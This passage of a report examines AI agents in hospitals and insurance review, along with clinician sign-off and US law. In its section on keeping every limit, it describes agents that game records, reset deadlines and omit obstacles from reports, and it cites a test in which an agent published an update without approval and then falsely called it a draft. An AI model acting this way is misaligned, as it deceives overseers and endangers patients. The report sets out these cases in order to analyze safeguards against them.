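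### Limits for three hospital agents

According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), most healthcare agents now gather evidence, draft documents and propose actions for a clinician to confirm. A hospital that wants an agent to act alone can begin with actions unlikely to harm the patient concerned. The limits below give the triage and utilization review agents one-way authority, meaning they can decide in the patient's favor but not against the patient.

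| Agent | What it may do alone | What only a named person may do | Default if something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Book visits and move them within each patient's limit | Decide what to do when no visit is free within an urgent patient's limit | The existing appointment stands |
| Triage agent | Raise a patient's urgency | Lower it | The highest level anyone has assigned stands, and a nurse gets an alert |
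| Utilization review agent | Approve care | Deny, delay or shorten it | A clinician gets the request, and any current coverage continues |

The ban on delay needs its own mechanism because an agent that can only approve care can still delay it by doing nothing. If the agent hasn't approved a request within, say, an hour, the software should automatically send it to a reviewer. The agent may ask the hospital for a missing document, but the deadline must still apply while it waits. The agent also shouldn't choose when to review a patient who is already in a nursing facility, because an earlier review can end her coverage sooner, as the nH Predict case showed.

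### What one-way authority costs

An agent that can raise a patient's urgency level but not lower it can't correct its own false alarms. Suppose it reassesses each waiting patient every half hour and has a 2% chance of wrongly raising the level each time. After six hours, or 12 assessments, it will have wrongly raised the levels of about 22% of the patients. Each of them moves ahead of someone else, and the longer wait can harm that person. The hospital could require two worrying readings in a row before the agent raises a level, except for the most dangerous signs, and have a nurse review raised levels regularly. It should also track how many patients with raised levels turn out to be seriously ill.

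In utilization review, an agent can cost more than it saves if it approves requests that a physician would have rightly refused. Suppose it approves 850 of 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, including 30 that should have been refused. At Medicare's average of $16,000 a stay, those 30 cost $480,000. If each human review costs $40, the agent saves $34,000 in reviewers' time on the 850 approvals.

A plan could respond by letting the agent approve only the clearest cases. Let q be the chance that a physician would rightly refuse a request. Ignoring the cost of care at home, automatic approval is cheaper than a review when:

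q × $16,000 < cost of review + cost of delay

If the plan counts only its own $40 cost for a review, the agent should approve without review when q is below 0.25%. But if a review also keeps the patient in the hospital for another day, costing the hospital $2,500, counting that cost raises the threshold to about 16%. A plan that doesn't pay for the extra day has a reason to set the threshold too low, so a regulator should ask whose costs the plan included.

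Providers may also learn which phrases lead to automatic approval, and agents that write requests for hospitals could learn them quickly. One-way authority is therefore poorly suited to services with a record of fraud, such as skin substitutes. For other services, the plan can have people check a random sample of approvals. It can also end automatic approval for providers who abuse it, without billing the patients.

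One-way authority doesn't fix a bad objective. An agent rewarded for low spending could stay within its limits while approving nothing and sending every request to a person.

### A scheduling agent in tests

Hasan, Salman and colleagues built an appointment agent called CareConnect that uses several of these layers (*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, 2026). A filter first compares the patient's message with lists of phrases in English and Arabic. If it detects an emergency or a request for medical advice or a diagnosis, the patient gets a fixed reply and the message never reaches the language model.

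Other messages go to GPT-4o, which can use eight tools, including ones to find, book, move and cancel appointments. The software checks that every tool request has the right format and a valid appointment number, and each slot's number is tied to a particular doctor. The model gets at most ten rounds of reasoning and tool use per message, and the system keeps logs.

In results reported in July 2026, CareConnect correctly completed 624 of 680 invented conversations, or 91.8%. Its lowest rate was 88.5%, for moving and canceling appointments. Of the 56 failures, 21 involved conflicting requests, 18 came from losing track of a long conversation, and 11 came from ambiguous dates such as "next Friday". The researchers say their checks caught every incorrect tool request before it reached the database. That claim is hard to reconcile with the failures over ambiguous dates, because a booking for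 the wrong Friday can still have a valid format.

An appointment cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated 75 cents for a receptionist. The 85% success rate given for receptionists comes from industry sources, and the researchers did not test any receptionists on the same conversations.

The agent responded correctly in 144 of the 150 conversations that tested safety, or 96%. If a hospital's agent handled 1,000 conversations a day and 2% of them involved a possible emergency or a medical question, it would have 7,300 such conversations a year, and a 4% failure rate would mean about 290 mistakes. With only 150 test cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, or roughly 150 to 600 mistakes a year. Not all would be dangerous, since answering a question about a vitamin is much less serious than missing a heart attack. The paper doesn't break the six failures down by type,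 though it reports that the agent identified the emergencies correctly.

Real patients may be harder to protect than invented ones. A patient with worsening heart failure might say only that she now needs three pillows to sleep, which can be a sign of fluid in the lungs. If the filter doesn't recognize the phrase, her message goes to the model as an ordinary booking request. The checks that Hasan and colleagues describe also don't compare a new date with a clinical limit, so a hospital would have to add that check. Without it, a valid request could move her visit from this week to next month.

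### Can agents supervise one another?

A hospital might instead have three agents negotiate, one representing the patient, one the doctor and one the budget. In Boresta and colleagues' October 2026 experiment on clinic appointments, discussion weakened the agents' adherence to their roles, which suggests that the patient's agent may not keep representing the patient. Three agents played an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers used ten clinic descriptions, along with versions of each altered to show longer waits or more overtime. The agents then discussed their ratings for three rounds, exchanging either numbers alone or numbers with arguments.

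Before the discussion, the intake agent, whose role was to protect timely access, rated waiting 0.56 points higher when the clinic's average wait rose by 25 to 40 minutes. After the agents exchanged numbers, the longer wait lowered its rating by 0.10 points. When they exchanged arguments too, the longer wait raised it by only 0.06 points. After exchanging numbers, agents still clearly gave their own priority more weight than the others did in only three of 12 comparisons. After exchanging arguments too, they did so in only one. Simply averaging the ratings preserved the differences, though the formula guarantees this.

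The agents' explanations did little to reveal the problem. When waits were longer, only 9% of the valid responses with arguments listed waiting time among the facts used.

Boresta and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty about the ratings would change the plan. They compared the best plan for the average weights with the plan that was most robust across the whole plausible range of weights. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and 5 of 6 for an emergency department. In one case, one plan had 50 minutes of total waiting and 6 minutes of overtime, while the other had 23 minutes of waiting and 16 minutes of overtime.

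The Charité study gives a better reason to use a second model. Its checker could only block an entry or let it pass, and had no role in a negotiation. Adding it to the fixed rules lowered the rate of high-severity errors by 3.5 percentage points.

### Keeping every limit and still doing harm

An agent can obey every written limit and still harm patients, because the limits apply to what the hospital records, and the agent can make the records look better without improving care. None of the studies above found an agent in a working hospital doing this, but hospitals did something similar under the readmissions penalty when they became more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

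An agent could get around these requirements by recording a patient's urgency as lower than it is. Removing its permission to edit the urgency level prevents it from doing this directly. But an agent that summarizes patients' messages for the triage nurse could leave out that a patient is short of breath, and the nurse would then choose the lower level herself. The nurse should therefore see the patient's own words next to the summary.

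The agent can also restart the time limit. If the limit runs from the latest booking, canceling and rebooking a visit gives the clinic another 14 days. A utilization review agent could do the same by returning a request as incomplete and treating the next version as new, as WISeR's rules do after 120 days. The limit should run from the first referral or request for the patient's problem, and no action by the agent should reset it.

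Sometimes the harm falls on patients the limit doesn't cover. Suppose a clinic has 100 visits a week, 30 for urgent patients and 70 for routine ones, and the number of urgent patients rises to 40 a week. The agent can schedule all of them on time by giving them ten of the routine visits each week. After ten weeks, 100 routine patients have lost their appointments, and some may have heart failure that a check-up would have caught getting worse. The agent could also send patients to another clinic, where their waits no longer count, or leave paperwork to hospital staff. A limit for routine patients would reveal the first problem, but finding the other two requires tracking patients and work across departments.

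Finally, the agent can leave an obstacle out of its report. Suppose it can't reach three urgent patients by phone and reports that every patient it contacted has a visit within the limit. The report is true, but it omits the three patients who have no appointment. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one agent published a status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required approval, then falsely reported that the update was still a draft.

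A gate can't catch the missing patients, because the agent took no forbidden action. The hospital has to compare all referrals with completed visits, using records the agent can't change, and have someone call each patient who was referred but has no completed visit.

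## Does a clinician's sign-off limit what the system can do?

UnitedHealth and Optum say that clinicians, not software, decide to deny care. Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, also signed the denials produced by its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported from internal records that they had signed more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

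### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

PxDx uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a doctor bills for a test that isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial. A Cigna medical director then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 150 doctors.

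Previously, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed a claim before Cigna denied it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims without checking them. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Those denials would have lost money if each claim had been reviewed individually. Signing denials in batches removed the cost of proper review, which had kept Cigna from denying small claims.

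Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test showed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to find one. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

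Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also says the system doesn't deny anyone care, because it reviews claims after treatment. Patients can still be left with the bill. A spokesperson said the system frees medical directors for more complex reviews, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but that description doesn't mention the patient's medical record.

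Many of the denials may have been correct. The former Cigna executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims the company had a right to deny, and nobody has published a count of the incorrect denials.

### The lawsuits over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge wrote that the plan's wording doesn't let an algorithm make the decision just because a medical director "pushes the button".

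The judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members under ERISA, the federal law on employers' benefit plans. If the patients win, the court could order Cigna to change how it reviews claims. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their care. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how PxDx worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

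Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent other patients by October 29 and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses are testifying jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. This evidence may show how long the doctors spent on each claim.

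### Why clinicians accept wrong suggestions

More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, as a reviewer with a long queue does.

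*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to wrong suggestions but not how often a real product makes them.

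Training doesn't remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large.

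*Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 and led the pathologists into error in only 12. Most randomized evidence also comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into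 their notes, though the doctors may have ignored those assessments.

### Do explanations help?

Explaining the software's suggestions may not be enough to help a doctor find its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they also saw visual explanations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations as a form of explanation. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 skin disease questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

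The researchers measured separately how often doctors accepted good advice and how often they resisted bad advice:

| Situation | What the doctor should do | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right | Switch to the AI's answer | 34.0% did | 76.9% did |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | Keep her own answer | 92.0% did | 34.8% did |

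The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most doctors found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, so trusting a supported answer was usually sensible. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and doctors who already found the AI convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, an insurer's software could easily quote a real coverage policy next to a wrong denial, and a reviewer might well take the quotation as support.

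### How many wrong denials would reviewers catch?

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials a day, 100 of them are wrong, and each reviewer has seven hours a day for cases. The number of wrong denials that reach patients is:

proposed denials × share that are wrong × (1 − share of wrong denials caught)

The shares caught in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the numbers work.

| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed | Share of wrong denials caught | Wrong denials that reach patients |
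|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 21,000 | 1, for 20 minutes | 0% | 100 |
| 1 minute | 420 | 3 | 20% | 80 |
| 5 minutes | 84 | 12 | 60% | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 42 | 24 | 80% | 20 |

If a ten-minute review costs $40 and a five-minute review costs $20, the longer reviews cost an extra $20,000 a day and catch 20 more wrong denials, or $1,000 for each additional denial caught. That is worth spending on a $16,000 nursing facility stay but not on a $350 blood test. For cheap tests, the insurer could ask the patient's doctor about a missing diagnosis code before denying the claim. Slower reviews also increase the insurer's spending on care, because it has to pay for the care whenever a reviewer catches a wrong denial.

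Longer reviews may also catch fewer errors than assumed in the table. Inexperienced radiologists got only a fifth of mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each case but similarly caught only a fifth of the wrong denials, 80 would still reach patients.

### What makes review a real limit

An insurer or regulator can check whether reviewers have enough time by dividing their working hours by the number of cases they sign. According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. That is about 2,900 per working day, or at most about ten seconds per claim in an eight-hour day.

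The reviewer also needs the full medical record, and the software shouldn't choose which parts she sees. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. But having the record isn't enough by itself, since the second doctor in van Terheyden's case cited his records and still reached the wrong conclusion.

The evidence for making doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis is mixed, though many researchers worry that seeing it first will anchor their judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but those who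 saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every doctor answered first, and many still gave up correct answers.

Deciding first also leaves a record. Chanda and colleagues could count the 23 spoiled answers only because they knew what each doctor had thought beforehand. An insurer that records only the final decision can't tell whether the software changed the reviewer's mind.

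The software shouldn't see the reviewer's opinion before giving its own, either. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Managers also shouldn't reward reviewers for speed or for agreeing with the software. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and UnitedHealth allegedly told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of its software's prediction.

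Finally, the insurer should measure how often reviewers override the software. A low rate could mean the software is accurate or the reviewers aren't paying attention. Independent clinicians can determine which by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the proposed denials. If they find that 10% are wrong but reviewers override only 2%, the reviewers are catching at most a fifth of the errors.

The insurer could also plant some denials in the queue that it knows are wrong, as long as it removes them before any letter goes out. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The insurer should plant some correct denials too, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every error while approving a lot of unnecessary care.

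### When the software is better than the reviewer

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Without AI, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study got nearly three in ten questions wrong. With AI, 37 of the 46 doctors improved and only one got worse. Everett and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of very poor scores, so it may make care more consistent as well as better on average. Their clinicians took 10 to 12 minutes per case with AI, so an insurer that spent that long on every claim would need many more doctors, and patients might wait longer for a decision.

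A human sign-off can make decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues found that AI alone scored at least as well as clinicians using it, though the difference could be due to chance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, the doctor failed to switch to the right answer 36% of the time.

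These trials strongly support using software to help with diagnosis, but they offer weaker support for letting it deny care, because the AI in them was designed to find the right answer. If an insurer's software is designed to save money, its mistakes will mostly be wrongful denials, and a reviewer who trusts it will approve them. Its accuracy in diagnosis tests wouldn't reveal this problem.

An insurer can use software to check reviewers' reasoning before a denial goes out, as well as to approve clear cases. In van Terheyden's case, a program could have alerted the second doctor that a patient can't document a vitamin deficiency before his first test.

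## What do present laws require of these systems?

US law regulates an insurer's refusal to pay for care much more closely than a hospital's decision about who waits. A Medicare Advantage plan can't stop covering a nursing facility stay because of a prediction alone, and in several states only a clinician can deny coverage on medical grounds. But a hospital can put an agent in charge of its appointments or beds without any federal agency reviewing the software first. Hardly any of these rules address the objective an agent is given to optimize.

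### When a Medicare Advantage plan can refuse care

The main federal rule is section 422.101 of Medicare's regulations (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, July 2026 text). A plan must decide whether care is medically necessary using the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. It can deny basic Medicare benefits only under the coverage criteria that the regulation allows. Saving money isn't one of those criteria, so the rule as written is a hard constraint.

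Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, a plan may write additional ones, but it must publish them with the supporting evidence. If it adds criteria to interpret a general Medicare provision, it must also show that their clinical benefits are "highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms", including harm from delayed care.

In February 2024, CMS explained that under the rule, a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it can't stop paying based on that prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies. A health professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

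The rule governs the reasons for a denial but not the steps leading up to it. A plan can still use a prediction to choose which day to review a patient, as UnitedHealth says it does with nH Predict. The section also doesn't mention how managers judge the staff who refer cases to physicians.

Patients can appeal a denial, but they can do little to enforce the rule in court, since federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims in the nH Predict lawsuit. Enforcement therefore depends largely on CMS, which needs information that the plans hold. Ziegler argues in *AI-Generated Denials* (2026) that the government must demand more of this information. In 2024, CMS proposed rules on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize them.

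### Deadlines and published figures

A January 2024 CMS rule sets time limits for prior authorization decisions. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and Medicaid programs have had 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven calendar days to answer others, with extensions in some cases. They must give a specific reason for each denial. Insurers on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace must also give reasons but don't have to meet these deadlines. KFF notes that the rule doesn't cover prescription drugs or most employer plans.

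An agent that had to answer within seven days but was otherwise free to save money could refuse every doubtful request on the seventh day, because a denial meets the deadline as well as an approval does.

The rule also requires insurers to publish figures every year, starting in March 2026. These include the shares of requests they approved, denied and approved after an appeal, and the average and median time they took to decide. But each figure combines all the services that need approval. Suppose a plan receives 100,000 requests a year, 500 of them for long-term care hospitals. Denying 65% of those 500 instead of 10% would affect hundreds of very sick people but raise the plan's overall denial rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

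### Rules on what reviewers can be paid for

Two other federal rules come closer to regulating a system's objective, though regulators wrote them with people in mind. In Medicaid managed care, where states pay private insurers to provide coverage, each contract must prohibit paying reviewers in a way that encourages them to deny medically necessary care. The ban covers companies as well as individuals, so a Medicaid insurer probably couldn't pay a reviewing company the way CMS pays the companies in WISeR.

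For most private health plans, federal rules prohibit insurers from hiring, paying or promoting reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. But software isn't paid or promoted, so an insurer could create much the same incentive by training a model to minimize spending. If it paid its staff and vendors a flat fee, it would not clearly break these rules.

Medicaid rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services, but KFF notes that the rules don't address AI directly.

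### What the state laws add

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is one of the strictest state laws. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the patient's doctor. Software that insurers use to review care can't rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

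The law doesn't prohibit software from approving care, so a utilization review program has roughly the one-way authority described earlier. The law also covers delays, which many rules about denials omit.

By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. KFF groups their requirements into several types. The last column of this table adds what each type leaves open.

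| Requirement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician makes every denial on medical grounds | Illinois | How long the clinician spends on each case |
| The software considers the patient's own history | Alabama | How much difference the history makes to the result |
| The insurer discloses that it uses AI | Utah | What the AI is trying to achieve |
| The insurer periodically checks the software's results | California | What level of accuracy is good enough |
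| The regulator can inspect the software | Texas, at any time | Whether the regulator has the staff to do it |
| The software must not discriminate, directly or indirectly | Washington | How to measure discrimination |

Whether a law stops an insurer's doctors from signing denials in batches may depend on its wording. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based "solely" on an algorithm, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). An insurer whose doctors sign in batches could argue that its decisions aren't solely automated, much as Cigna argued about PxDx. Arizona requires medical directors to "individually review" prior authorization denials and to use independent medical judgment. Batch signing would be much harder to defend under that wording, though PxDx reviews bills after treatment rather than requests for prior authorization.

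Many of these laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes that type of care. Indiana's March 2026 law prohibits insurers from using software to switch a claim to a cheaper billing code on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's record.

At least 25 states have also issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The bulletin makes clear that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and that regulators can ask how an insurer developed, tested and used a system. This gives regulators in states without a new law some basis for investigating.

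### The plans that states can't reach

California's SB 1120 probably doesn't protect patients in self-insured plans, in which an employer pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process them. The federal benefits law ERISA generally exempts these plans from state insurance law. If two women in San Francisco carry cards from the same insurer and need the same operation, SB 1120 protects the one whose employer buys insurance but probably not the one whose employer has a self-insured plan.

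State rules on coverage decisions generally don't bind self-insured employer plans, which cover about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage, according to Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025). They generally don't bind Medicare Advantage plans either, since federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of those plans except on licensing and solvency. The 74-year-old woman with heart failure therefore gets little from her state's AI law if she is in a Medicare Advantage plan. In KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says it's unclear how much effect the state laws will have.

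Self-insured plans must still give every claim a "full and fair" review under ERISA. The Department of Labor, which enforces this requirement, has not said how it applies to AI. But the department sued a large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without evaluating each one, and KFF reports that the case ended with a fund to compensate members. ERISA may therefore already prohibit the worst practices.

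The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that restricts state regulation of AI and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The administration later recommended that Congress replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards but leave states free to enforce general laws against fraud and protect consumers.

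Neither step has repealed a state law on insurance reviews. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law in this way. Congress had not enacted the recommendations by early December 2026. But the group, which advocates for people with low incomes, thinks the threat of lawsuits puts real pressure on states.

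Some state rules would be easier to override than others. The executive order singles out AI laws with new protections against discrimination, which puts provisions like Washington's at greater risk. A rule that a physician must make every denial doesn't need to mention AI, so a state could keep it as an ordinary insurance law. Removing the state laws without a federal replacement would leave many patients with less protection, though supporters of national standards reasonably argue that a company working in 50 states shouldn't need 50 versions of its software.

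### Emergency patients

The strongest clinical limit on hospitals is the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA). A hospital that takes part in Medicare must examine anyone who comes to its emergency department and asks for care, to find out whether they have an emergency condition. If they do, the hospital must stabilize them or transfer them safely. It can't delay the examination to ask how they will pay. A large hospital that breaks these rules can be fined more than $100,000 for each violation and lose its place in Medicare, and a patient harmed by a violation can sue.

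An agent can't satisfy this duty by assigning a triage level, because triage determines the order in which patients are seen and does not count as the examination. Sending a patient home based only on her triage score would therefore break the law.

But EMTALA sets no maximum wait in minutes. Many courts have also interpreted the duty to examine as a duty to give a patient the same examination the hospital would give anyone else with her symptoms, so a mistaken diagnosis isn't by itself a violation. If triage software underestimated the same symptom in every patient, the hospital could meet this standard and still endanger many of them. Those patients might have a malpractice claim under state law, but only after they were harmed.

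EMTALA generally stops applying once the hospital admits the patient in good faith, so it doesn't limit a program that plans discharges from a ward. Medicare patients who think they are being discharged too soon can ask an independent reviewer to decide, but this doesn't protect a patient who is too ill or confused to object.

### Discrimination by software

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Regulations issued in 2024 apply it to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that hospitals, doctors or insurers use to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals, doctors and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

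Impact Pro did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched its software for tools that do would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. When HHS issued the regulations, it also explained that the provision on decision support tools does not cover patient scheduling. The scheduling methods that made Black patients wait longer would therefore fall outside that provision but still be subject to the general ban.

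That ban may now be weaker. HHS has eliminated disparate impact as a way to show racial discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. The Impact Pro case fits this description well, since the developers chose cost as the label for ordinary business reasons. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so similar cases will probably be harder to bring under Section 1557 too, though courts may disagree about how far the change extends.

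### Model cards end on December 28

The federal government also certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool in a "model card". These include who paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it works. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

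Both requirements end on December 28, 2026, under a rule called HTI-5 from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that date for most of the rule. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to its summary of the proposal. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the model cards.

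ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other rules cover the safety and fairness of algorithms. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, but points out that a hospital's purchasing and safety teams could use them too. Most public comments opposed the removal.

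Hospitals could use the cards to spot a bad objective before buying a tool. A purchasing team that read "predicts total medical spending" on the card for a tool meant to choose the sickest patients would at least know what to ask. The cards described the product and not what managers did with it, so a 1% target for matching predicted stays would not appear on one. After December 28, hospitals can still require the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

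### Why a scheduling agent may need no approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and software can be a device. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for the "administrative support of a health care facility". The law's examples include appointment schedules, admissions, billing, decisions about eligibility for health benefits, and the analysis of past claims to predict future use of care.

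The exclusion covers much of the software that can misdirect care to save money. An agent that fills appointments or assigns beds can fall under it, as can an insurer's review program. The last example comes close to describing Impact Pro.

The exclusion depends on the software's purpose, regardless of how much harm it could do or whether anyone approves its actions. In 2016, appointment software mostly recorded what a clerk had decided. An agent that moves a heart-failure patient's visit from this week to next month does something much riskier, but the same exclusion can apply. The law lets the FDA regulate some other kinds of excluded software, including decision support for clinicians, if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but it doesn't give the agency that power over administrative software.

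The exclusion made sense for most of what it covers, because FDA review of every billing program and stock list would cost a great deal and protect almost nobody. But if a scheduling agent reads a patient's message and judges how dangerous her symptoms are, the FDA could still treat that function as a device, even though the rest of the software is administrative.

Decision support for clinicians has its own exclusion, with stricter conditions. The software must give recommendations to a health professional and let her check the reasons for herself, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. It can't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software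 meets the other conditions.

The guidance is less favorable to software for urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to check the reasoning. An emergency triage tool may therefore count as a device. This exclusion doesn't cover an agent that acts on its own, since it isn't advising anyone. An agent that only handles appointments doesn't need the exclusion.

### Emergency triage in the European Union

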